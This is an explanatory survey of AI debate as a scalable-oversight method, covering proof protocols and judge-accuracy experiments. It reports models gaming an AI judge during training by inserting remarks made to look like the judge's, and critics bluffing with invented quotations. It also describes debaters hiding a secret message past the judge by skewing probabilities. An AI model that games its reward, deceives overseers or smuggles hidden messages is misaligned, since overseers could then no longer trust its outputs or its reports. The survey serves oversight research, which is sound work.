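But Bob had to know which half of Alice's count was wrong. He can count the primes below a million himself. For numbers with 200 binary digits, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes around 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which no computer could finish. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

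### Human debates about physics

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported what happened when people played the debate game. One debater defended the right answer to a physics problem and the other defended a wrong one. Barnes and Christiano chose judges who could reason well but knew little physics. Each judge had got all five questions right on a reasoning test and at least one easy physics question wrong.

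Dishonest debaters found several ways to cheat, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop them. Some debaters used vague words and decided later what they had meant. The new rules let an opponent question a copy of the debater that has seen only the earlier part of the debate, which exposes a change of story. When the debaters are human, a teammate who has read only that part can answer instead. Other debaters made statements that were each true but misleading together, so the new rules also let an opponent dispute the overall impression as well as the individual statements.

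One tactic, the obfuscated argument, still worked after all of these changes. A dishonest debater could often produce a long argument in which nearly every step was right. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was false, but neither knew where the mistake was. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, such an argument was possible for every physics problem they had been studying, including problems about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string.

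The honest debater's best reply is that each step has a small chance of being wrong, which sounds like a weak objection. Judges can't solve this by distrusting long arguments, because the honest arguments were long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments, and each already had about 30 steps. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure about a single step. Small doubts add up, as they do in a long mathematical proof. A judge who is 99 per cent sure of each of 60 steps should be only 55 per cent sure of the conclusion, if the doubts are independent.

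An expert may also know the answer for reasons he can't present in a debate. Someone who has solved hundreds of physics problems may see at once that an answer is wrong, but a judge can't check that experience. The honest debater then has to construct a step-by-step argument, even though he didn't reach his own view that way. An AI model that has learned from a huge number of examples could easily be in the same position.

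### The factors of RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the difficulty with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A computer can quickly prove that the number isn't prime with a test that reveals nothing about its factors. Finding the factors is far harder, and much of the encryption on the internet has relied on this being hard.

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. A number that isn't prime always has a prime factor no bigger than its square root, which in this case has 309 digits. Alice picks a number X somewhere below the square root and makes two statements:

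1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor up to X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor between X and the square root.

If both statements were true, the number would be prime. Bob knows that one of them is false, because the smaller of the two secret primes must be in one of the two ranges. But he can't say which statement is false without learning something about the factors. If he guesses, Alice splits the range he chose and makes two more statements like these. She can do this about a thousand times before a single number is left, so Bob's chance of guessing right every time is less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

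(Barnes and Christiano split all the possible factors at X, not just those below the square root. That version doesn't quite work, because one of the secret primes is below the square root and the other above it. Whatever X is, Bob can then name a statement that must be false.)

Bob can offer his own argument that the test shows the number isn't prime and that there is a proof that the test works. But Alice can reply that this proof contains a mistake and that she doesn't know where. The judge now has two arguments, each with an opponent who is sure it is wrong but can't point to the error. If the judge checks a few steps of each, Bob's will all be right, and Alice's almost certainly will be too. Bob can counter Alice's argument but can't invalidate it. Scott Alexander may have kept changing his mind about Velikovsky because he was given only counterarguments.

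Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular argument would fool a judge for long. Bob could explain that the proof behind his test is simple enough for Alice to find a mistake if there were one, whereas nobody expects to find a factor of RSA-2048 by looking. The physics arguments contained no similar clue.

The example also depends on factoring remaining hard. In early September 2026, the largest RSA number anyone had factored had 260 digits, according to Scientific American. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) reports that an engineer at Anthropic factored a 270-digit number that month with Claude's help, using a lot of computing power but no new method. On 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but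 the companies didn't say which kinds. The cryptographer Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, had already concluded from a US government warning that the problem was probably in elliptic curves, which RSA doesn't use, and that RSA might be fine for now. Nobody has publicly factored RSA-2048, but it is now harder to be sure that nobody can. If somebody does, theorists will need another hard problem for their example, but Bob will face the same difficulty.

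### Writing out every step

Alice's trick works because she can make a statement about an astronomical number of possible factors in one line. In 2024 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, in which she can't do this. Alice has to write out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob reads it, and if he finds a bad step, he points to it, and the judge checks only that step.

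To defend her claim about RSA-2048 under these rules, Alice would have to write out a check of every possible factor, and she would never finish. An honest debater can write out the test that shows the number isn't prime, because it takes only a few thousand multiplications. The method is called "doubly" efficient because the honest debater and the judge both have a feasible amount of work.

Many steps in real arguments depend on opinions about which people may disagree. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes how the method handles such steps. Alice states the probability that a human judgement on the step would be "yes". The debaters then draw the answer at random with that probability, using a random number they produce jointly so that neither can rig it. Bob can stop the debate at any step and dispute Alice's figure. The judge settles the dispute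 by collecting many independent human judgements on that one step and working out the true proportion of "yes" answers. With the constants in the proof, the judge would need at least 19 million judgements, but theorists tend to choose such constants to make a proof easy, so a practical version might need far fewer.

The bigger drawback is having to write everything out. In the programming example, the coder would have to document why every piece of the program works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a significant sacrifice, because debate was attractive for letting the two sides go straight to the version number. Barnes and Christiano had made a similar point in 2020. If there is enough computing power to write out and check every step, a model that imitates a human checker can read the whole argument, and there is little need for a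 clever debate.

### Making Alice find the error

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving tried another approach, prover-estimator debate, which they and their colleagues corrected in July 2026. Alice again splits her claim into smaller ones, but Bob now only gives a probability that each is true, instead of having to say which is false. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns a reward in proportion to how far off he was. The claim she picked becomes the subject of the next round, and in the last round a human judgement replaces Bob's estimate.

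Suppose Alice splits the possible factors of RSA-2048 into 100 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of the 100 claims is false, so he gives each a 99 per cent chance of being true. Alice doesn't know which one is false either. Whichever she picks is almost certainly true, so Bob's estimate is only one percentage point off and she earns very little. If she splits that range into another 100, he will be off by about a hundredth of a point. Bob therefore wins this game, whereas Alice won the original one if nobody could find the flaw.

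These rules reject some honest arguments. Suppose Alice has a sound proof in 100 steps, and Bob says that one step is wrong but he can't tell which. He gives each step a 99 per cent chance of being correct, so he is only one percentage point off on each step, but he completely rejects a true conclusion. Because his error on each step is so small, Alice gains little by correcting him. The protocol can't distinguish her proof from an obfuscated argument, so it rejects both.

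Alice is therefore sure of winning with a true claim only if she has a stable argument for it. An argument has stability ρ if, when each smaller claim has a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a chance of at most ρε of being wrong. For the 100-step proof, ρ is 100.

Bob also needs more computation than Alice. The amount includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of smaller claims in each round. With ten claims, that factor is about a billion, so Alice can use only a few per round. Bob's guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and his winning strategy may depend on how Alice plays.

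The main theorem in the 2025 version was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake, corrected it and became co-authors. All three then worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol.

### Penalising fragile arguments

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano suggested that debate could still work for robust arguments, meaning those that would be wrong only if they contained many mistakes. The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 requires this robustness. Alice splits her claim into smaller ones and says which are true. If Bob can show that her conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks one of the smaller claims at random, and they debate that claim next.

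Suppose a claim counts as true if a majority of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it. There are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 of them support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she must be lying about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance of finding a lie, which is just over a quarter. If he makes ten independent checks, the chance that he finds no lie is at most about 6 per cent (0.75¹⁰).

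Now suppose Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. One lie is enough to make a false claim look true. Bob has a 2 per cent chance of finding the lie if he checks one paper at random, and a 20 per cent chance if he checks ten. To be certain, he has to check all 50. Under the new rule he doesn't need to find it, because Alice loses if he points out that the conclusion depends on a single paper.

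Alice loses even if exactly 50 papers do support the claim. Li and colleagues think this is reasonable when each step depends on somebody's judgement, since it would be odd to put much trust in a conclusion that one misjudged paper could overturn. If Alice is honest, she has to look for an argument that depends less on any single step, and there may not be one. The rule works poorly for mathematics, where one wrong step can ruin a proof, but a program like Lean can check proofs.

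### Measuring sensitivity

Li and colleagues measure how fragile an argument is by its sensitivity, which they also write as ρ because it turns out to be equivalent to stability. Suppose Alice has split her claim into q smaller ones and given an answer to each. Call a group of these claims sensitive if reversing her answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. Bob gives each claim a weight t of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive group add up to at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that makes this possible:

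ρ = minimum of t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q

Bob then picks a claim of weight t with probability t/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her false answers would reverse it, so those answers form a sensitive group. Their weights add up to at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. He needs to know how Alice's conclusion follows from her answers, but nothing about the papers.

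When Alice says that 66 papers support the claim, every sensitive group contains at least 17 of them, so Bob can give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or just under 4. When she says that 50 do, each of the 50 is a sensitive group by itself and needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50.

Whether a paper is correct is also a hard question, so Alice may have to split the question into smaller claims too. If the debate goes through d rounds of splitting before a person judges the last claim, Bob has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of ending up at a lie. The table assumes three rounds, each with 99 claims and the same sensitivity.

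| Alice's answers in each round | ρ | Chance that one run finds a lie |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 are true, and a majority is enough | 4 | at least 1 in 64 |
| 50 of 99 are true, and a majority is enough | 50 | at least 1 in 125,000 |
| All 99 are true, and all have to be | 99 | at least 1 in 970,299 |

A chance of 1 in 64 is small, so the judge has to repeat the debate. About 290 runs, each needing one human judgement, are enough to catch a false claim 99 per cent of the time. Checking everything would take qᵈ = 99³ = 970,299 judgements.

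Honest debaters also have a stronger guarantee than in prover-estimator debate. If Alice's claim is true and she has a sturdy argument for it, she wins by answering honestly, whatever Bob does. If her claim is false, Bob can follow the same procedure whatever strategy she uses, and it works on every question, not just on average. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, because neither system has to keep adapting to changes in the other's strategy.

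### A limit on every protocol of this kind

Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that the only way to learn what a person would decide is to ask. They gave the judge every advantage, including an honest Bob and a view of Alice's whole argument with all its branches. Suppose every split in the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the final claims are all different. To reach the right verdict with a probability of at least 1 − ε, the judge then needs m human judgements, where

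m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ

With ρ = 4, three rounds and an error rate of 1 per cent, m is at least 63. The protocol needs about 290, so a better one could cut the work by at most four fifths. For the argument in which all 99 claims have to be true, m is at least about 951,000 under any rules of debate.

The proof works because a liar can put a false claim wherever the judge is least likely to look. If the judge asks only a few questions, there is always some small set of final claims that would reverse the conclusion but that the judge will probably miss.

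Theorists can overcome such limits when they can look inside the black box. A weak computer can check another computer's enormous calculation if it can use the code of the program involved. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do the same with human judgement, because that would more or less require reading the code that produces people's opinions. They leave open whether some weaker assumption about judges would help.

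### Judges who make mistakes

All of these proofs treat human judgement of the final, simple claims as correct. Real judges make mistakes even on simple claims, and experiments have measured how often they reach the wrong verdict after a full debate.

Small error rates matter here because the chance of catching a lie is also small. If the judge gets 1 per cent of the final claims wrong, an honest Alice loses 1 per cent of the runs, while a dishonest one, with ρ = 4 and three rounds, may lose only about 2.5 per cent. If a single loss in 290 runs counts as failure, an honest Alice fails about 95 per cent of the time. The judge could count defeats instead. In 1,000 runs an honest Alice would lose about 10 and a dishonest one about 25, which is usually enough to tell them apart, but only if somebody knows the judge's error rate.

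Running more debates doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time. Irving and colleagues worried that people judge arguments by what they already believe. The debaters may both rely on a fact that the judge thinks is false. For example, someone who pictures evolution as a ladder could rule against a correct statement about monkeys in every debate where it came up.

### Winning honestly with another aim

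Even if debates always end in the right verdict, they can leave the judge with a false impression of something else. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice correctly argues that it is, but she chooses her evidence to suggest that poor maintenance caused the damage. Nobody asked about maintenance, so her opponent, Bob, gains nothing by disputing it, and the judge may wrongly blame the maintenance crew.

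Barnes and Christiano's rule about misleading impressions doesn't cover this, because it applies only to impressions that affect the answer to the question under debate.

Holland and colleagues studied the problem in doubly-efficient debate to show that it is not only a matter of wording. Alice has a hidden message, either "yes" or "no". If the message is "yes", she reports a probability slightly higher than the true one at each step, and if it is "no", slightly lower. If the change is small enough, Bob has no grounds to object and she wins about as often as before. But her changes are all in the same direction, so the record of the debate gradually reveals the message. The amount revealed grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the change, until the whole message is revealed.

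With the constants in their proof, the change has to be smaller than 1 in 2,400, so it would take millions of steps to guarantee that a large part of the message gets through. This makes the result less alarming for short debates. But a debater who argues in ordinary language has much more freedom than one who can only adjust probabilities, as the bridge example shows.

They suggest letting Bob also object when Alice's figures lean the same way over many steps. If he can look at the last 100 steps together, he can detect a lean about ten times smaller than he could in a single step. An honest Alice who is right would still win at least 60 per cent of the time, while one who leaned far enough to be detected would win less than 1 per cent. The judge has to do more work to settle such objections.

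This catches Alice if she distorts her figures, but she may not need to. Holland and colleagues also describe a search problem with several correct answers, where a system can send a message by favouring some over others. Every answer it gives is correct, so Bob has no error to point to.

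## How well judges decide in AI debate experiments

Researchers test how often judges of AI debates reach the right verdict by asking questions whose answers the researchers already know and giving the debaters an advantage over the judge, such as access to a text or greater skill. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. The judge can question the consultant, but there is no opposing debater to rebut the consultant's claims.

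*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst case of training on human ratings, in which the adviser deliberately makes a wrong answer sound true instead of learning to do so by accident.

### Stories the judge hasn't read

Most early experiments used hard reading comprehension questions about long texts. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew a text write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole text did no better with these arguments than without them. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the group added a round of counter-arguments, which didn't help either.

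One or two rounds may have been too few. Michael and colleagues let the judge decide when to stop. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debating team, argued about science fiction stories that the judge could not read. Debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies.

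When the AI model GPT-4 did the arguing, judges were right 78 per cent of the time in debate and 80 per cent in consultancy, a difference too small to be conclusive. GPT-4 kept repeating quotes, and it was bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges were wrong 13 per cent of the time when it did so as a consultant, compared with 40 per cent when a human consultant did.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues improved AI models' arguments by generating 16 versions of each and keeping the most persuasive.

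| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

AI judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, because persuasiveness helped the honest side more. But the judges became less accurate when consultants were more persuasive. These results are some of the best evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found a similar benefit from training models to win.

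However, the result depends on the quotes. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge couldn't find out. Duane Gish's audiences had no similar tool to confirm that a protein he cited was real.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks in mathematics, programming, logic and images. Debate beat consultancy on all of them when the researchers assigned the consultant's answer at random. But when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone, according to the summary of the study in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Beating consultancy is a fairly low standard, since a judge may do better by ignoring an adviser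 who is wrong half the time.

### Hidden evidence, haste and overconfidence

Michael and colleagues went through every human debate and consultancy that the judge got wrong and noted the causes. A mistake could have several.

| Cause | Mistaken consultancies | Mistaken debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | 52% | – |
| Honest side failed to use important evidence | 20% | 46% |
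| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 20% | 38% |
| Dishonest side played on a false intuition | 24% | 29% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |
| Style or emotional appeal won the judge over | 8% | 8% |

There were only about 25 mistakes of each type, so a single case changes a percentage by about four points. Still, the table suggests why an opponent helps. A judge questioning a dishonest consultant has to guess what the consultant is leaving out, while an opponent who has read the story can quote the missing part. Stopping after one round loses that advantage, because neither debater has been able to answer the other.

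Judges were also too sure of themselves. Even when they were at least 95 per cent confident after a human debate, they were right only 88 per cent of the time. The scoring system in the experiment shows how much this costs. If p is the probability the judge gave to the right answer, and he asked for t extra rounds, his score was

score = log₂ p − 0.05t

A judge who says "50 per cent" straight away scores −1. A judge who always says "95 per cent" scores −0.07 when right and −4.32 when wrong, so he has to be right more than 78 per cent of the time to average better than −1, even with no extra rounds. The average score was −0.89 for human debates and −1.24 for human consultancies. Judges in human consultancies picked the right answer in 74 per cent of cases, but they would have scored better by saying "50 per cent" straight away every time.

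Confidence can still help identify which verdicts to trust. When Khan and colleagues excluded human verdicts with less than 75 per cent confidence, they kept 65 per cent of the questions, and 94 per cent of the remaining verdicts were right.

### Judges who start with the wrong answer

People who hear an argument about vaccines or evolution often have strong views on the subject, unlike people who hear one about a science fiction story they haven't read. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) therefore used claims about COVID-19 and recruited judges with differing beliefs. Carro and colleagues, by contrast, chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, mirror-image molecules and pictures of black holes.

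For each topic, the researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people who held a true general belief and people who held a false one. One question asked about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The right answer was that the government banned them. The wrong answer was that the government paid for research and then decided the flights weren't viable, which would appeal to someone who thinks supersonic aircraft don't exist. Judges chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

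Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance, but people became more confident.

The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks. With two answers to choose from, people who started at 41 per cent would have reached about 50 by guessing at random. Each of the five conditions had roughly 100 people, giving a margin of error of about ten points, so 57.6 per cent isn't clearly better than guessing. The group that read a debate before discussing it with others offers some support for debate. Its accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent before the discussion began, though that rise was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

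The researchers also gave the debates to weaker AI models. In the table, p is roughly how often chance alone would produce a change at least as large as the one observed, adjusted for the number of tests.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
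| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

Most of the models were still far more accurate than the people, even after the debate had made some of them worse. Their training data probably included the facts, so a debate had less room to raise their accuracy and more room to lower it. Claude Sonnet 4's fall could be due to chance, and it did no better with a consultant, when its accuracy fell from 84.4 to 76.6 per cent. Gemma, a much smaller model, ended up slightly less accurate than guessing.

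Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the debaters are moderately more capable than the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5 to gain much, and Gemma may be too weak to follow the arguments. But people gained the most, even though the gap in ability between them and the debaters was presumably the largest, so the explanation must also depend on some other difference between people and models.

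The researchers also told models to hold a true or a false view of the topic, to imitate prior beliefs. Debate then pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further in the direction it already leaned. Its accuracy rose from 91.4 to 93.4 per cent with the true view and fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the false view rose from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent, which is closer to what the inventors of debate would hope for. It is hard to tell how much of this reflects belief, because the instructions asked the models both to answer authentically from the assigned viewpoint and to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that never changed its view may just have been role-playing as instructed.

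Confidence predicted accuracy less well here than in the story experiments. Only 28 per cent of people rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, and they were right 75 per cent of the time.

### Several judges at once

Combining people's verdicts seemed to help. When Carro and colleagues grouped their judges and weighted each vote by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it, the best human result in the study. Letting people discuss the debate in a group before they voted added nothing.

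Groups of AI judges tended to conform. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned views, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up during discussion 25.8 per cent of the time, while one with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7 per cent of the time. Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. Copies of one model share their mistakes, like the guru's followers in Goldman's example. When the panels contained different models with different personas, the pattern reversed, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent.

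### Whether debate gives better training labels

Training a model with debate requires a judge that can label thousands of answers as right or wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested AI judges on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. A stronger model solved each problem. A critic, which was another copy of that model, then said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model from the same company gave the verdict. In consultancy, the solver defended its own answer without a critic. Neither setup required a model to argue for an answer it thought was wrong.

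The researchers measured the judges with macro-F1, because plain accuracy rewards a judge who accepts everything when most answers are right. For each of the two verdicts, "right" and "wrong",

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of those verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of such answers that the judge identifies. Macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 60.8 per cent of answers are right, a judge who accepts them all is 60.8 per cent accurate. His F1 is 0.756 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", so his macro-F1 is only 0.378.

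*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added mathematics problems. The table shows macro-F1 for three formats, followed by the gain in accuracy from debate over consultancy.

| Task | Debater / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate | Accuracy gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | 10.8 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 10.9 |
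| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 7.6 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | 1.3 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | 0.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | 2.5 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | 5.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | 1.5 |

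Debate helped a lot in the first three rows, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. The gain depends partly on the prompt. Simpler instructions for the judge cut the larger Qwen pair's gain on programming from 14.0 points to 7.3.

In mathematics, much of debate's apparent advantage over consultancy comes from judges doing worse with consultancy. All three judges did worse when they heard the solver defend its answer than when they saw only the answer. Two of them did at least as well with only the answer as with a full debate.

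Elasky and colleagues think debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checks what the critic says. As a judge, the smaller gpt-oss model often didn't check. Among the correct verdicts they reviewed on programming problems, it had worked through the solution itself in 67 to 82 per cent of those reached without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent of those reached with one. With a critic, it mostly summarised the critic's opinion instead.

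Even judges that gained from debate seem to have relied heavily on the critic. The larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Questions the critic gets wrong are probably harder for the judge too, so deference may not explain the whole gap. But a judge that mostly repeats the critic's verdict offers little protection against a dishonest critic.

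Further argument after the critic's opening statement rarely changed the verdict. The judges in the first three rows reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94 to 99 per cent of the time. This fits poorly with the original idea of debate, which depends on several rounds of narrowing the disagreement.

Julian Michael, who co-led the 2023 study, objected online that this wasn't really adversarial debate. He argued that a critic who is free to agree is more like an assistant to the judge, and that the experiment can't show what happens when one side is determined to deceive. He also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate. Elasky and colleagues then published the plain accuracy figures, which show smaller gains in most cases but the same general pattern.

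### Training on the judge's approval

A judge's occasional mistakes matter much more once a model trains on his verdicts, because the model learns which mistakes he makes. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval can make a model's wrong answers more convincing, so evaluators get worse at spotting its errors. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) mentions a related result from fact-checking, where explanations from an AI model made people faster but also led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

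In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a critic can prevent this when the judge is an AI model. They trained a model on competition mathematics. The judge was a weaker model that stayed fixed throughout. It voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward r was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, a critic attacked the solution before the judge voted and received 1 − r. The same model played solver and critic.

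Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge. It declared problems flawed, wrote in an authoritative tone and inserted remarks made to look like the judge's. Thirty per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained such remarks. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. Rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

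With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without one. Training on the true answers gave 77.3, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap:

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45

The two-point gain is small. The fact that accuracy then stayed near its peak matters more, because when nobody knows the right answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall and so can't stop training at the best moment.

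The researchers had to limit the length of the critic's arguments to get this result. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms until it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Khan and colleagues had capped the length of arguments for the same reason. Limits of up to 150 words fixed the problem, but they also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Kenton and colleagues think that without a restriction like this, training with debate will by default teach models to exploit the judge.

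Telling the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. One version of its instructions asked it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only serious flaws. It often conceded at first, but its reward depended on the solver losing. By the end it rarely conceded and quibbled over the wording of problems.

When the researchers weakened the judge by taking away its private reasoning and limiting it to 50 words, the critic began to bluff. It invented quotations, accused the solver of misreading the question and wrote in capitals. Under these conditions, letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable. This may explain why rebuttals seemed useless in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, where the critics had not been trained to win.

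Even training a critic to persuade the judge of the truth was hard. With the right answers available, the model quickly learned to tell good solutions from bad ones, but it was slow to learn how to convince the judge. Perhaps the judge changed its verdict too rarely or voted too inconsistently. A refuter could likewise know that a claim is false and still fail to convince the judge.

### Mistakes on small claims

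A judge may err even when he has only one small claim to settle. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

More checks don't necessarily solve the problem, because each one is another chance for a true claim to be wrongly rejected, as in the repeated debates that an honest Alice sometimes loses. Zhang and colleagues add that, because a person's effort is limited, extra checks leave less of it for each one.

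### What a better experiment would look like

None of these experiments was designed to test obfuscated arguments. Beth Barnes and Geoffrey Irving discussed this online after the first version of prover-estimator debate came out. Irving thought later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes wanted well-trained, well-informed human judges who engage deeply with each question. She also wanted researchers to ask whether debate gets the right answer "with very high reliability", instead of whether it beats another method by a statistically significant margin. Irving agreed that this high standard had set her 2020 physics experiments apart from some of the later ones.

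Her reason was that detecting a small advantage takes many debates, so each one has to be cheap and therefore shallow. By the formula used for the vaccine studies, an experiment needs about 256 debates and 256 consultancies to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 84 and 74 per cent. Michael and colleagues had 154 debates and 96 consultancies.

A demanding standard can be much easier to test. If debate gave the right answer 99 per cent of the time, three or more wrong verdicts in 20 debates would happen in only about one in 1,000 experiments. Researchers could therefore spend days on each of 20 hard questions, with expert debaters doing their best to mislead a trained judge, and still learn whether the method falls short of that standard. Passing the test would prove less than failing it, because a method that is right only 90 per cent of the time would get through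 20 debates without a mistake about one time in eight.
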